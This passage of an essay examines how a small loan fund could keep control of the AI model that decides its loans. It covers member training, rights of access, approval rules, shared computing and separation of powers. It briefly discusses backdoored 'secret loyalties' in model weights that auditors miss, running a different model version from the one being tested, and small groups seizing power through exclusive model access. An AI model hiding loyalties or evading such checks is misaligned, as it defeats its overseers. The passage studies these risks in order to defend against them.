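A member who only learns to use the model gets more out of it, so by Emerson's reasoning the fund depends on it more. Learning to question its answers helps her catch mistakes that are visible in a single file, but it probably wouldn't have exposed the engineer who redefined "young business", because each of the resulting decisions looked reasonable by itself.

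Testing would have exposed that edit, but it wouldn't help if an engineer refused to restart the model, so the fund also needs other people who know how to run the model and have the passwords. Someone who can adapt a different model to the fund's rules also reduces the provider's power. The ability to run and change the model creates a risk, because anyone who can restore a prompt can also tamper with it. The fund could limit this risk by requiring two people to act together.

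### Why training might weaken the engineers' control

The argument for training members assumes that the engineers keep their control because few other people can check or replace them, that training increases the number who can, that the fund will let newly trained members act on what they find, and that those members will do so. If any of these assumptions is false, the members may learn a good deal without gaining any influence.

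The engineers have control partly because few others have their knowledge, but also because they have the passwords. The provider has the weights, so a member with the same knowledge as the engineers still couldn't change a decision without access. Without training, though, fewer members may well be able to check decisions as they get out of practice.

In the early 1970s, a Norwegian trade union began testing whether training produces people who can check a system, and whether those people then get to use their skills.

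### The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union

Kristen Nygaard, a researcher at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo, had helped to design Simula, a programming language that companies used to analyse and plan work and production. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, he recalls realising that these analyses would affect the content and pace of people's jobs, mostly for the worse. He wanted companies to work out the best plan from the employees' point of view as well as the managers', but he expected those paying for the analyses to refuse, so in 1967 he turned to the trade unions.

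He joined a discussion group of union members from workshops, chemical plants, hotels and the public sector, as its only researcher. The group decided against teaching members what programmers, engineers or managers learned. They thought such courses reflected their authors' aims, and that accepting them uncritically would amount to brainwashing themselves. They wanted material that started from workers' concerns, such as safe jobs and a say in how the company was run. None existed, so they treated writing it as a research task.

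In 1970 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union applied to a state research council for funding. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) reports that a note behind the application set the goal of building knowledge at least equal to the employers'. The committee handling the application met in the offices of the industry's employers' association, which tried to move the project to a technical institute in Trondheim that it trusted more. The union's leaders refused, and the project began at the Norwegian Computing Center in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers taking part. The employers did agree to give the researchers information about the planning and data systems at four companies.

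Under the first plan, two researchers would study these systems, interview workers about what they wanted and write guidelines. Nygaard grew uneasy about this over the summer. He concluded that it would produce some reports and two researchers who were informed on the workers' behalf, but leave the workers themselves no better able to act. That autumn the steering committee decided that only actions by the union, nationally or in the workplace, would count as results, and that reports no longer would.

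About 30 union members took part at each of the four companies, in groups of six to eight. The researchers wrote them a textbook on planning, control and data processing, finished it in May 1972, and then worked as their consultants. Each local union chose its own subject. The union at Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer, evaluated a new control system, and the union at the Øglænd bicycle factory examined the planning of a new building. The members wrote much of the reports themselves and presented them to their colleagues, who voted on important decisions in the usual way. According to Nygaard, one local union got its company to modify a production control system in several important ways.

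The project ended in spring 1973, after about 120 people had helped produce eight reports. As far as the accounts show, the workers mainly learned to question and test systems. They got changes made by negotiating with the people who could program.

Agreements on the use of computers followed quickly. In 1974 the local union at Viking-Askim, a tyre manufacturer, asked Nygaard for help when the company planned a new production system. The union won an agreement that gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using such systems. Elgsaas and Hegna call this the world's first data agreement. The national federations of unions and employers signed a similar one in 1975, which let workers elect "data shop stewards", representatives who specialised in computer systems. Norway had about 2,000 of them when Nygaard later wrote his account. A 1977 law extended rights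 to information, training and participation to all enterprises in Norway, and also covered planning systems that didn't use computers.

### Rights that workplaces often don't use

The Norwegian project is good evidence that ordinary workers can learn enough to assess a complex system, at least with two researchers to help them. How much this mattered in the long run is disputed. Elgsaas and Hegna argue that computers entered Norwegian workplaces largely without conflict because of the unions' involvement and the law that resulted. But Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, and their explanation is hard to test because we can't know what would have happened in Norway without the project.

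Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, were much less favourable about the Scandinavian projects that followed this example, finding no sign that the approach had greatly changed daily workplace practice. One well-known project, UTOPIA, worked with graphic workers to design a computer system for newspaper production and a more democratic way of organising the work. The designers had the skills to offer this alternative but no power to make anyone accept it. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet bought the system, but its managers refused to adopt the new organisation, and the journalists' union opposed it too.

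Kraft and Bansler also list problems that other researchers had found. Local unions lacked the time and knowledge to follow the approach, and often relied on one or two enthusiasts. Representatives joined the process after managers had made the important decisions.

More recent figures suggest that this is still a problem in Norway. Bråten, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Digitalisation, privacy protection and union rep participation*, surveyed 1,182 Norwegian businesses. Among those with union or safety representatives, only 34 percent said that union representatives had helped decide which new digital technology to buy, and almost half said they had involved neither kind of representative. The businesses may have overstated how much they involved representatives. Companies with union representatives, safety representatives and data protection officers were also more likely to have protected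 employees' privacy in new systems. The representatives and officers may have brought this about, but larger or better-run companies may simply be more likely both to have them and to protect privacy.

People also leave rights unused. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reported in 2016 that Norwegian workplaces had many rights and institutions they weren't using. In *English summary of Faforeport 2026:08* (Huseby and Trygstad, 2026), about one in four shop stewards from three Norwegian unions said they didn't have enough time for their duties, and stewards asked to be involved earlier in decisions. The study covered their work in general, so it can't show how many would find time to examine an AI system.

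Members of DAOs have stronger formal rights than these shop stewards but rarely use them either. Balietti and colleagues cite a study in which participation averaged around 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations, although many corporate votes are cast by large investors that employ staff to do it. Training could make technical proposals easier to follow, but it can't give members the time or energy to take part.

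The fund would therefore need to decide when trained members get involved, and give them time to take part, before it paid for any courses. Otherwise its engineers could switch to a new model before letting the members test it.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition for Māori

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, built its own AI system instead of negotiating over someone else's. It wanted to transcribe its archive of spoken Māori, much of it from elders who had grown up with the language. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read out phrases. Within ten days it had some 310 hours of speech with matching text, enough to train a first speech recognition model.

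Te Hiku kept both the recordings and the skills to work with them in-house. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data, and it licenses access under the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, for uses that benefit Māori. Its own staff can test, run and change the model. If a company had bought the recordings and supplied the finished software, Te Hiku's staff could at best have tested and run the model, and the organisation would have had little to bargain with if the price rose.

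Speech recognition suits this approach because any fluent speaker can hear when the software gets a word wrong. Thousands of people can therefore judge it without technical training, whereas few can recognise a bad ranking of loan applications. The model also only transcribes speech and makes no decisions for the community. Te Hiku still relied on software tools and processors made by others, and it couldn't stop outsiders from collecting other recordings. OpenAI, for example, trained its speech model Whisper partly on Māori audio from the internet. Most of the people who contributed their voices also didn't gain technical skills from the project. They have an institution they can hold to account, but a small technical team still runs the system.

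### The duty to support AI literacy in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some training compulsory. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Act defines this as the skills and understanding needed to make informed use of AI, including how to interpret its output, and to be aware of its risks, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Human Resources In The EU*.

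A reform known as the Digital Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty from 27 July 2026. The European Commission had proposed abolishing it for organisations, but the legislators kept a softer version (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" (quoted in 9am.works, 2026), but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. National authorities enforce the duty. OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización* notes that the law prescribes no particular course or certificate. In an example it cites from the Commission, employers whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts must tell them about risks such as invented facts.

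That example teaches people to use a model and question its output, but not to test the model across hundreds of cases or restart it without the engineers. The Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by requiring the people who oversee them to have the necessary competence. But the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

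The duty also covers staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf, but not most of the people affected by the organisation's decisions. The loan fund would have to support AI literacy among its engineers, and perhaps among a committee that works with the model, but it would have no such duty to a member who only votes. The revised duty is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

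### Experts for German works councils

In Germany, a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them in a company, can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it needs one. Since June 2021, the law has presumed that an expert is necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council therefore no longer has to argue that it needs help in these cases, but it must still agree with the employer on whom to hire and at what price.

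Bringing in an expert suits representatives who have little time. An expert can test a system in a week, while a council member might need months to learn how. But the council still has to know what to ask, and it needs help again when the provider releases a new version after the expert has left. Keeping the same expert on call would help, but the council would then depend on that person too. The right to bring in an expert also doesn't help employees without a works council, and most German workplaces don't have one.

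### A teachers' academy funded by AI companies

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to it, and the union hopes to train 400,000 teachers over five years. If the academy had no other money, it could spend less than $60 per teacher. That might pay for a short workshop, but hardly for a course in evaluating models.

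The union presents the academy as led by teachers, and the companies' funding doesn't prove that they will control what it teaches. But the sponsors sell models to schools, so they benefit when teachers become skilled at using those models. They could influence the syllabus without editing any lessons, because staff who expect to ask them for more money might leave out how to switch to a competitor or when to do without AI.

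Nygaard's group had this worry when it rejected the managers' courses. Its own project also needed outside money, but the group got it from a public research council and resisted the employers' attempt to choose who would do the work. One way to judge the academy is to look at what its graduates can do. If teachers learn to compare the sponsors' models with others, using essays they have already marked, they can tell their schools when to reject a product. The same test applies to training under Article 4, where the employer usually chooses the syllabus.

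### Outdated skills and new insiders

Some AI skills date quickly. A trick that improves one model's answers may not work on the next version, and instructions for restarting the fund's system become useless when the engineers rebuild it. Knowing how to test a model stays useful for longer. A member who runs the same old applications through each new version and compares the results can test future models the same way. The fund should therefore devote most of its training to testing, and practise restarting the model often enough to find outdated instructions.

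Trained members could also become a small group with power of their own. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.54 percent of them, the people who had built or run the organisation held enough votes, on average, to steer it alone. Elgsaas and Hegna acknowledge that a few experts drove much of Norway's computer policy. Elgsaas went from the union project's steering committee to leading a government inquiry and sitting on the Labour Party's data committee. He and Hegna attribute this to a small country having few people who understood both computers and politics, not to a conspiracy.

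Nygaard tried not to become indispensable, but found it unpleasant when he succeeded. Two Danish colleagues told him about an invitation to teach a week-long course at Denmark's trade union school, and he began planning it enthusiastically. They had already decided that he shouldn't take part, except perhaps on the last day. Members are more reliably protected by electing their testers and replacing some of them every year than by an expert's willingness to step aside.

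### How many members the loan fund would have to train

Suppose the fund tests its model every month, and two trained members always do this together so that neither can hide a result. They are volunteers, so each has only an even chance of being free in a given month. If the fund has trained n members, and their absences are unrelated, the chance that at least two are free is

1 − (n + 1) / 2ⁿ

This comes to 94 percent for seven members and 96 percent for eight, so the fund needs about eight testers. If a fifth leave each year and nobody replaces them, five will remain after two years, and the chance will fall to 81 percent. Training two new testers a year would prevent that. In July, when many people are on holiday at once, the fund may need to arrange its test in advance.

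The testers would rerun past applications under the old and new prompts. With 60 applications a month, an edit that alters one decision in 50 would show up at least once in the latest month's applications with a probability of about 70 percent. Using the last three months raises this to

1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰ = 97 percent

A language model can also decide the same application differently on two occasions, so the testers must run the old prompt twice to see how many decisions change without any edit. They also need to read the edit history, because an instruction that names the printing firm may leave every old decision unchanged. They should compare some of the model's inputs with the applicants' original records.

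Five other members could learn to restore an old prompt and start the fallback. If each has a 50 percent chance of being free on a given day, at least one will be available 97 percent of the time. A second member, who needs no training, could hold half of the password. Keeping these five separate from the testers means nobody checks their own changes. No member has to learn to adapt a new model, since the fund can hire an outside firm for that while it relies on the fallback.

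The remaining members need less training, but they still need some, because the testers can only report what they find and it takes a majority to dismiss an engineer. A two-hour session could teach them to read the testers' report and ask what the testers left out.

| Group | Members | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| People who can run the model | 5 | 15 | 75 |
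| Everyone, including both groups above | 100 | 2 | 200 |

The total is 515 hours in the first year. If a monthly test takes two people four hours each, the testing adds 96 hours a year. By comparison, spending half an hour on each of the year's 720 applications would take one person 360 hours. Checking the engineers is therefore feasible for the fund, but it uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, especially at the beginning.

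The fund can make collusion harder by drawing each month's two testers by lot. If two of the eight are friends of the engineer, the chance that both are drawn is one in 28. The testers would still be unlikely to find a secret loyalty that the provider had trained into the weights, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed to find one even when looking for it.

The engineers could also show the testers one version of the model while another version approves the loans. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often suspect organisations of running a different program from the one they claim to run. It describes systems that can issue a very hard-to-forge certificate showing that a particular program produced a particular output. A cheaper precaution for the fund would be to check whether the version under test would have approved loans the fund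 has already paid out. Either way, the testers need access to the live system or its records, and the engineers can refuse it unless the fund's rules require them to grant it.

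## Access to the model and a share in its control

The loan fund's testers need to run the live model on old applications and read the edit history. They don't need the weights or permission to change the prompt. An organisation that promises its members "access to the model" could be offering them a say in its decisions or only the ability to log in and use the model.

### Six kinds of access

| Kind of access | Control point it opens | What it leaves closed |
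|---|---|---|
| Using the model | None, apart from what the user types in | The prompt, permissions, version and weights |
| Reading its logs and instructions | None, but members can see what others changed | The power to reverse a change, and often the provider's own instructions |
| Testing it | None, but members can see what a change does | The power to refuse the change |
| Holding the weights | The weights, version and off switch of that copy | The copy that the organisation uses, unless it adopts this one |
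| Having computing power | Hosting and, for someone who also has the weights, fine-tuning | Closed models, and the organisation's permissions |
| Voting on changes | Every control point where the rules make the vote binding | Everything the rules don't cover, above all the provider's training |

Logs and tests give members oversight. Members can find out that the engineer redefined "young business" and complain, but the new definition stays until somebody with control over the model removes it.

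A member who downloads the weights of an open-weight model controls only her own copy. She can make it rank the printing firm last, but the bank will still pay the loans that the fund's copy approves. The fund as a whole gains more from holding the weights, because the developer can't take them back.

A binding vote takes some control away from the engineer, because she needs the other members' consent to make an edit. But members who can't test the edit have to rely on her description of it when they vote, and members who can't read the logs won't know if she made the edit without their consent. Members therefore need to be able to run tests and read logs for their vote to be an effective check, and a login to the model adds almost nothing to that.

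### Why wider use need not mean shared control

AI companies often say they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people use the phrase for four goals: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share it. Seger and colleagues call the last goal the democratisation of governance.

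The loan fund could achieve the first three without the fourth. Even if it gave all 100 members a login, invited them to suggest test cases, and paid them a dividend from the money it saves on loan officers, the engineer could still change the meaning of "young" on her own.

The goals can also conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that mainly helps pharmaceutical researchers but that others could use to find new toxins. If more of the public shared in governing the tool, they might decide that fewer people should have access to it. Seger and colleagues therefore treat wider use, development and profit-sharing as good only when the people affected want them. They also suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should talk about accessibility.

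### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write principles for a language model. They trained the model with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns to give answers like the ones picked.

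For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training couldn't fulfil, 275 statements remained.

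An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the levels of agreement in the two groups:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.

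*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection. Suppose group A makes up 65 percent of the participants. If 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B support a statement, 83 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. No statement could qualify without the support of at least 72 percent of each group. But this protects only minorities that the algorithm identifies as a group. If 5 percent of the people in each group reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.90 and easily qualifies, even if those people are the ones it would harm.

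About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
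| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who compared the models' answers, and they work like chess ratings. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 percent of the time. The paper's summary calls the models equivalent on harmlessness, though its results section describes this gap as barely statistically significant. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give one.

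These tests can't show whether the model followed the public's principles, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The constitution also had no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, so that was left to the model.

The researchers made many choices that participants couldn't overrule. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, decided which submissions to remove, set the cut-off, merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions. They tried to limit their own influence by having several people work independently and publishing the data. But participants had no vote on the final text, and Anthropic decided what to do with it. It later added one principle based on this research, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution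 for its Claude 3 models.

Anthropic claims that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The experiment supports the claims about representation and transparency better than the one about accountability. A thousand people had a say in principles that company staff would otherwise have written, and others can check how the researchers processed their votes. But if Anthropic had ignored the result, the participants could have done nothing about it.

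### Models and computers in public hands

Public institutions can also build and release models. More than 1,000 volunteers created BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, over a year. According to Seger and colleagues, the company Hugging Face coordinated the volunteers and the French government provided funding. This approach spread development much more widely than is usual for a commercial model.

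Apertus is a later example. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with the code and documentation of the training data, so auditors can search the data for planted examples.

Anyone with suitable computers can run Apertus. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the smaller one takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card. The larger takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several data-centre processors. If the loan fund rented four of these processors at an assumed $3 an hour each, running the model all month would cost about $8,800. Renting them for only six hours, to rank one month's applications, would cost $72.

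Apertus's developers reported in 2025 that it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Commercial models have improved a great deal since, so that result is a poor guide to how Apertus compares with them in late 2026. The fund can get a better comparison by running last year's applications through both Apertus and the model it uses now, then checking which of the borrowers each chose had repaid.

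The Swiss team could train Apertus because it had Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000, and Britain's Isambard-AI has more than 5,000. Companies work on a much larger scale. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at a single site in early 2025, and the largest sites have grown since.

Public computing programmes mainly serve researchers and, in Europe, start-ups and small firms. The US pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, relies partly on computing that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute. These programmes let people train and study models outside the big companies, but an organisation such as a loan fund can't rely on them for daily work like approving loans.

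Small organisations could own a standby together. The permanently running standby priced earlier costs $120,000 a year, which the fund should pay only if it expects a sudden stoppage more than about once in eight years. If 20 funds shared the machines, each would pay $6,000 a year, and the standby would be worthwhile at a 0.6 percent yearly risk of a stoppage. But the funds would probably all need it on the same day, because they might all use the same provider. If each needs six hours to rank its applications, the last fund would wait five days for its ranking.

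Shared ownership may also not last. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which suggests ways to make AI companies more democratic, describes how the Visa payment network began as a cooperative of banks that did not want to depend on a rival's credit card. It later passed to investors. The 20 funds would need rules on who may sell the machines and what happens to a fund that leaves.

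### Who sets the aims, runs the model and checks it

Some AI systems set rules that shape what people do, act on those rules, and produce verdicts that people treat as final. Hamilton Mann, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, compares these functions with legislative, executive and judicial power, and argues that organisations should separate them so that no one holds all three. In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (November 2026), he argues that practical checks and balances would protect both an organisation's autonomy and the people its AI systems affect. He had explained the idea a month earlier in an interview with Rosenstein, *Three Questions for Hamilton Mann, Author of Trias Algorithmica*.

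James Madison called the accumulation of these three powers "the very definition of tyranny". The legal scholar Sunstein (2025), who begins with that passage, points out that the separation of powers is six separations, since each branch must stay out of the work of the other two. At the loan fund, the engineer who redefined "young" broke one of these separations by making policy while carrying it out. The testers would break another if they repaired the faults they found, because the next month they would be checking their own work.

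Dividing the work among three models achieves little if the same engineers configure all three. The fund has to give the jobs to different people. For example, the members could vote on lending policy, and a panel of five members, chosen by lot each year, could decide what any unclear wording in the policy means. The engineers would run the model, and the testers from the training plan would check it and report to everybody.

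It is hard to decide what counts as policy. *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), an address to a conference on digital governance, borrows a distinction from software design between policy, which sets the aims, and mechanism, which carries them out. It argues that AI may help with mechanism but has no legitimate role in defining policy. "Young business" shows how easily mechanism becomes policy. A post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect argues that turning a law into code is never a purely technical exercise, because legal concepts allow different interpretations and the coder has to choose one. Whoever turns a vote into a prompt has to make the same kind of choice.

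American administrative law, which governs how the US Congress delegates decisions to expert agencies, suggests a way to separate major edits from minor ones. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The fund could judge edits by their effects and, for instance, require the engineers to take any edit that changes more than five of the last 180 decisions to the panel for a full discussion. The new definition of "young" reversed the result for four applicants in one round. Over three similar rounds it would reverse 12, so the engineers would have to take it to the panel.

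Agencies must also give advance notice of a new rule to the people it affects, consider their comments and state the true reasons for the rule. As Caputo points out, courts can check whether an agency did this even if they can't judge the decision itself. Most members can likewise check the procedure even if they can't judge the decision. If the engineer had to record her reason and list the affected applicants a week before the change, her brother's name would be on the list. She could no longer wait for a complaint and then say that two years seemed reasonable.

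### Two approvals for a change

Smaller edits also need a check. The fund could require one engineer to write each change and one panel member to approve it. Suppose each of the three engineers has a 5 percent chance in any year of being willing to make a corrupt edit, and each panel member has a 5 percent chance of being willing to approve one. If an engineer can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is

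1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent

If she needs an approval and may ask any of the five panel members, the chance that the fund has both a willing engineer and a willing approver is about 3 percent. If the fund draws the approver by lot, the figure falls to

0.143 × 0.05 = 0.7 percent

This estimate assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others' and that an honest approver would report a corrupt engineer. Carelessness is the bigger danger, because an approver who signs without reading is as useful to her as a dishonest one. If three in ten of the honest approvers sign without reading, the risk rises to about 5 percent. The panel can guard against this by occasionally submitting a harmless but obviously wrong edit to see who signs it.

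The rule applies to changes and not to loans, so a panel member who refuses to approve anything can't stop the fund from lending. The old prompt stays in force, which favours whoever likes it. The engineers could take advantage of this by claiming they have no time to write a change they dislike. The members would then need the right to have someone else write it.

### Instructions that everyone can read

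If the fund publishes its prompt, a rejected bakery can read how it defines "young" and ask why it got no bonus. Model providers have begun to publish some of their instructions. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the licence lets anyone use the text for free, and that customers can compare the model's answers with the text and report differences. OpenAI has released its own rules under the same licence.

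People can hold the company to a published text, but they need tests to find out whether the model follows it. The text may also be incomplete. Anthropic's constitution describes further guidelines the company might give Claude on specific subjects, such as medical advice and cybersecurity. These must not conflict with the constitution, but they could still affect what a customer's model recommends.

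Publication also helps dishonest applicants. Someone who knows that the bonus ends at five years may register an old business under a new name. The fund could publish the lending criteria and show its fraud checks only to the panel and the testers. The logs also need protection because they contain applicants' accounts. The fund can remove names from the files it gives the testers, except when they check a loan against the original records.

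### Several suppliers and a right to leave

The fund could send most applications to its main provider and one in five to another company's model. An employee at one provider could then no longer affect every loan. The fund would also use its fallback every month and notice if the two models began to treat similar businesses differently. The models may still share some errors, and the fund would have to maintain two sets of instructions.

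Organisations can also divide the work by layer. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends that different bodies own different parts of the chain of AI services, and gives the Linux operating system as a model. One person makes the final decisions about its core, a democratically run community called Debian maintains a widely used version, and companies such as the one behind Ubuntu adapt that version for their customers. The fund could keep the prompt and the program that makes payments, while one company supplies the model and another hosts it.

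A right to leave is useful only if the fund can take what it needs. The contract should let the fund export its logs, prompts, test cases and tuning data in a form other software can read, and should require the provider to keep the old service running during the move. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers rights of this kind. A fund that has fine-tuned a closed model usually can't take the resulting weights, because they include the provider's own weights. It can tune another model on the same examples, then check the result on past applications.

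The members need a right to leave too. A member who dislikes how the fund lends could withdraw her savings, but if many did so at once, the fund might have to call in loans. A notice period would prevent that, and would also give the others time to ask why she was leaving.

### Rechecking the loan fund's choke points

A choke point has to be unavoidable, controlled by only a few parties and impossible to replace in time. The table assumes that the fund has adopted these measures, along with the fallback and training described earlier, and that most of its loans can wait three days.

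| What lending needs | Who would have to refuse to stop it | Replacement | Still a choke point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model | The provider or its host | The fallback, on another host, within three days | Only for loans that can't wait |
| People to run the system | All three engineers and the five trained members | An outside firm, within weeks | No |
| Payment | Nine of the ten people who can sign, since any two are enough | Not needed | No |
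| Records for adapting another model | Everyone with a copy, including the treasurer | Not needed | No |
| Approval of changes | All five panel members | Not needed, since lending goes on under the old prompt | No |

The check also reveals a fault in the training plan, under which a second member holds half of the password to the fallback. If nobody else has that half, she can stop the fallback from starting by refusing to type it in. The fund should give that half to three members.

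Control is still uneven. The provider can retrain its model without asking anyone at the fund, and the testers might not notice a narrow bias. The engineers still know more about the system than anyone else. But the provider can't demand much by threatening to stop the model, and an engineer needs someone else's approval to change what it decides.

### Dependence on large companies

These rules don't cover the companies that supply chips and computing. In *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that people can inspect, reuse and adapt open AI models, but that openness alone doesn't spread power. A few companies still dominate the computing, data and development tools that people need to build models and run them widely.

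They are right about who can build the next generation of models, as the gap between public supercomputers and xAI's site shows. The argument is weaker for a small organisation that already has a good enough model. No chip maker can switch off Apertus on the fund's own machine tomorrow. The fund can therefore protect its lending with an open model, but using one does little to reduce large companies' power over everyone else.

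### Misuse of strong models

Wider access also gives the model to people who would use it to do harm. A user who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Attempts to limit access have often failed. Seger and colleagues note that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but somebody leaked them about a week later. When Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that can clone an artistic style, an outsider reproduced it in 11 days.

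The risk of criminals misusing a released model depends on the model. A loan fund that downloads weights already on the internet gives criminals nothing new. Releasing a model that can plan attacks on power stations could give them a new capability, and the failures at Meta and Google suggest that its developer should not rely on partial restrictions.

But members can share control of a model without sharing its weights. The fund's panel can approve changes to a closed model's prompt, and participants in the public constitution project never worked directly with the model Anthropic trained. Seger and colleagues list options between full release and secrecy, such as letting approved outsiders study a model on the developer's computers, or releasing it in stages, starting with a weaker version to see how people misuse it. The public could also share in the decision to restrict a model, as it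 does through laws on medicines and treaties on nuclear weapons.

### Consultation without force

An organisation can consult everyone and still do what it had already planned. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes that AI companies set up councils of experts and members of the public, but leaves open whether the councils' decisions would bind the company. Proposals that would give outsiders more power include a seat on the board and a "golden share" that lets an outside body stop the company if it violates its mission in specified ways.

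The fund could enforce its panel's decisions by instructing its bank to stop automatic payments if the testers certify that the engineers are running a prompt the panel hasn't approved. The engineers would then gain nothing by ignoring the panel. The condition for stopping payments has to be narrow, since two testers with a grudge could otherwise stop the fund's lending. Payments could resume once any of the five trained members restored the approved prompt.

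Who takes part also matters. Seger and colleagues warn that decisions by self-selected participants have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, and they prefer groups drawn by lot to reflect the population. A panel drawn by lot would include members who never attend meetings, though the fund can't make them read the files. Staff are better informed but have interests of their own. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten times the normal votes when it went public in 2021. The Collective Intelligence Project presents this as a good example but cautions that employees don't always act in the public interest, especially when a few of them stand to become rich.

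### Urgent repairs

OpenAI reduced the worst of GPT-4o's flattery quickly because its staff could edit the system prompt on a Sunday night. If the loan fund needs 12 hours to find an approver and has to pause lending until then, each emergency costs about $10,000, so two a year would cost $20,000. The approval rule reduces the yearly risk of a corrupt edit by about 13.5 percentage points. If such an edit leads to one bad loan like the $60,000 loss on the printing firm, that reduction is worth about $8,000 a year, and a strict rule would cost more than it saves.

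The fund can solve most of this by treating urgent changes differently. Any engineer could restore the last approved prompt on her own, which is enough if the latest edit caused the fault. If applicants have instead found a hidden instruction that works against every version of the prompt, she could add a temporary line that expires after 48 hours unless the panel approves it. The fund could hold back any loan that depends on that line until the panel has reviewed it. A dishonest engineer would then gain little by inventing an emergency, because no money would leave the account before the review.

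A bank that blocks stolen cards can't hold back its decisions for two days, so it has to let a few people on duty act immediately and can only review their actions afterwards. Those people would have more control than the fund's engineers, so the bank should rotate them and keep records that they can't alter.

### Where a few people should keep control

Relying on others' expertise is sometimes reasonable. Caputo observes that Congress would have to rebuild itself to do the work of its agencies, and would then stop being a representative legislature. The fund's members would face the same problem if they voted on every line of the prompt. They can let the engineers make edits without a vote when those edits change hardly any decisions and anyone can undo them.

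The case for concentration is stronger for dangerous models. If stolen weights would let criminals attack hospitals, each additional holder is another person they could bribe or hack. A developer can reasonably keep such weights among a few employees, while outsiders test the model and help decide on its release. But the public also has reason to worry about a small group with exclusive access to a powerful model, since that was one of the routes to a coup. Few people should be able to copy the weights, and none of them should be able to use or retrain the model alone.

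Concentrated control can also protect people from the members. Suppose most of the fund's members vote to stop lending to immigrant-owned businesses. The applicants have no vote, and the engineers would have to carry out the policy, but a provider whose model refuses to discriminate would obstruct it. A court enforcing a law against discrimination would be better protection, because a provider can change its rules whenever it likes. Until a court acts, the provider's refusal may be the only thing that ensures the applicants are considered fairly.
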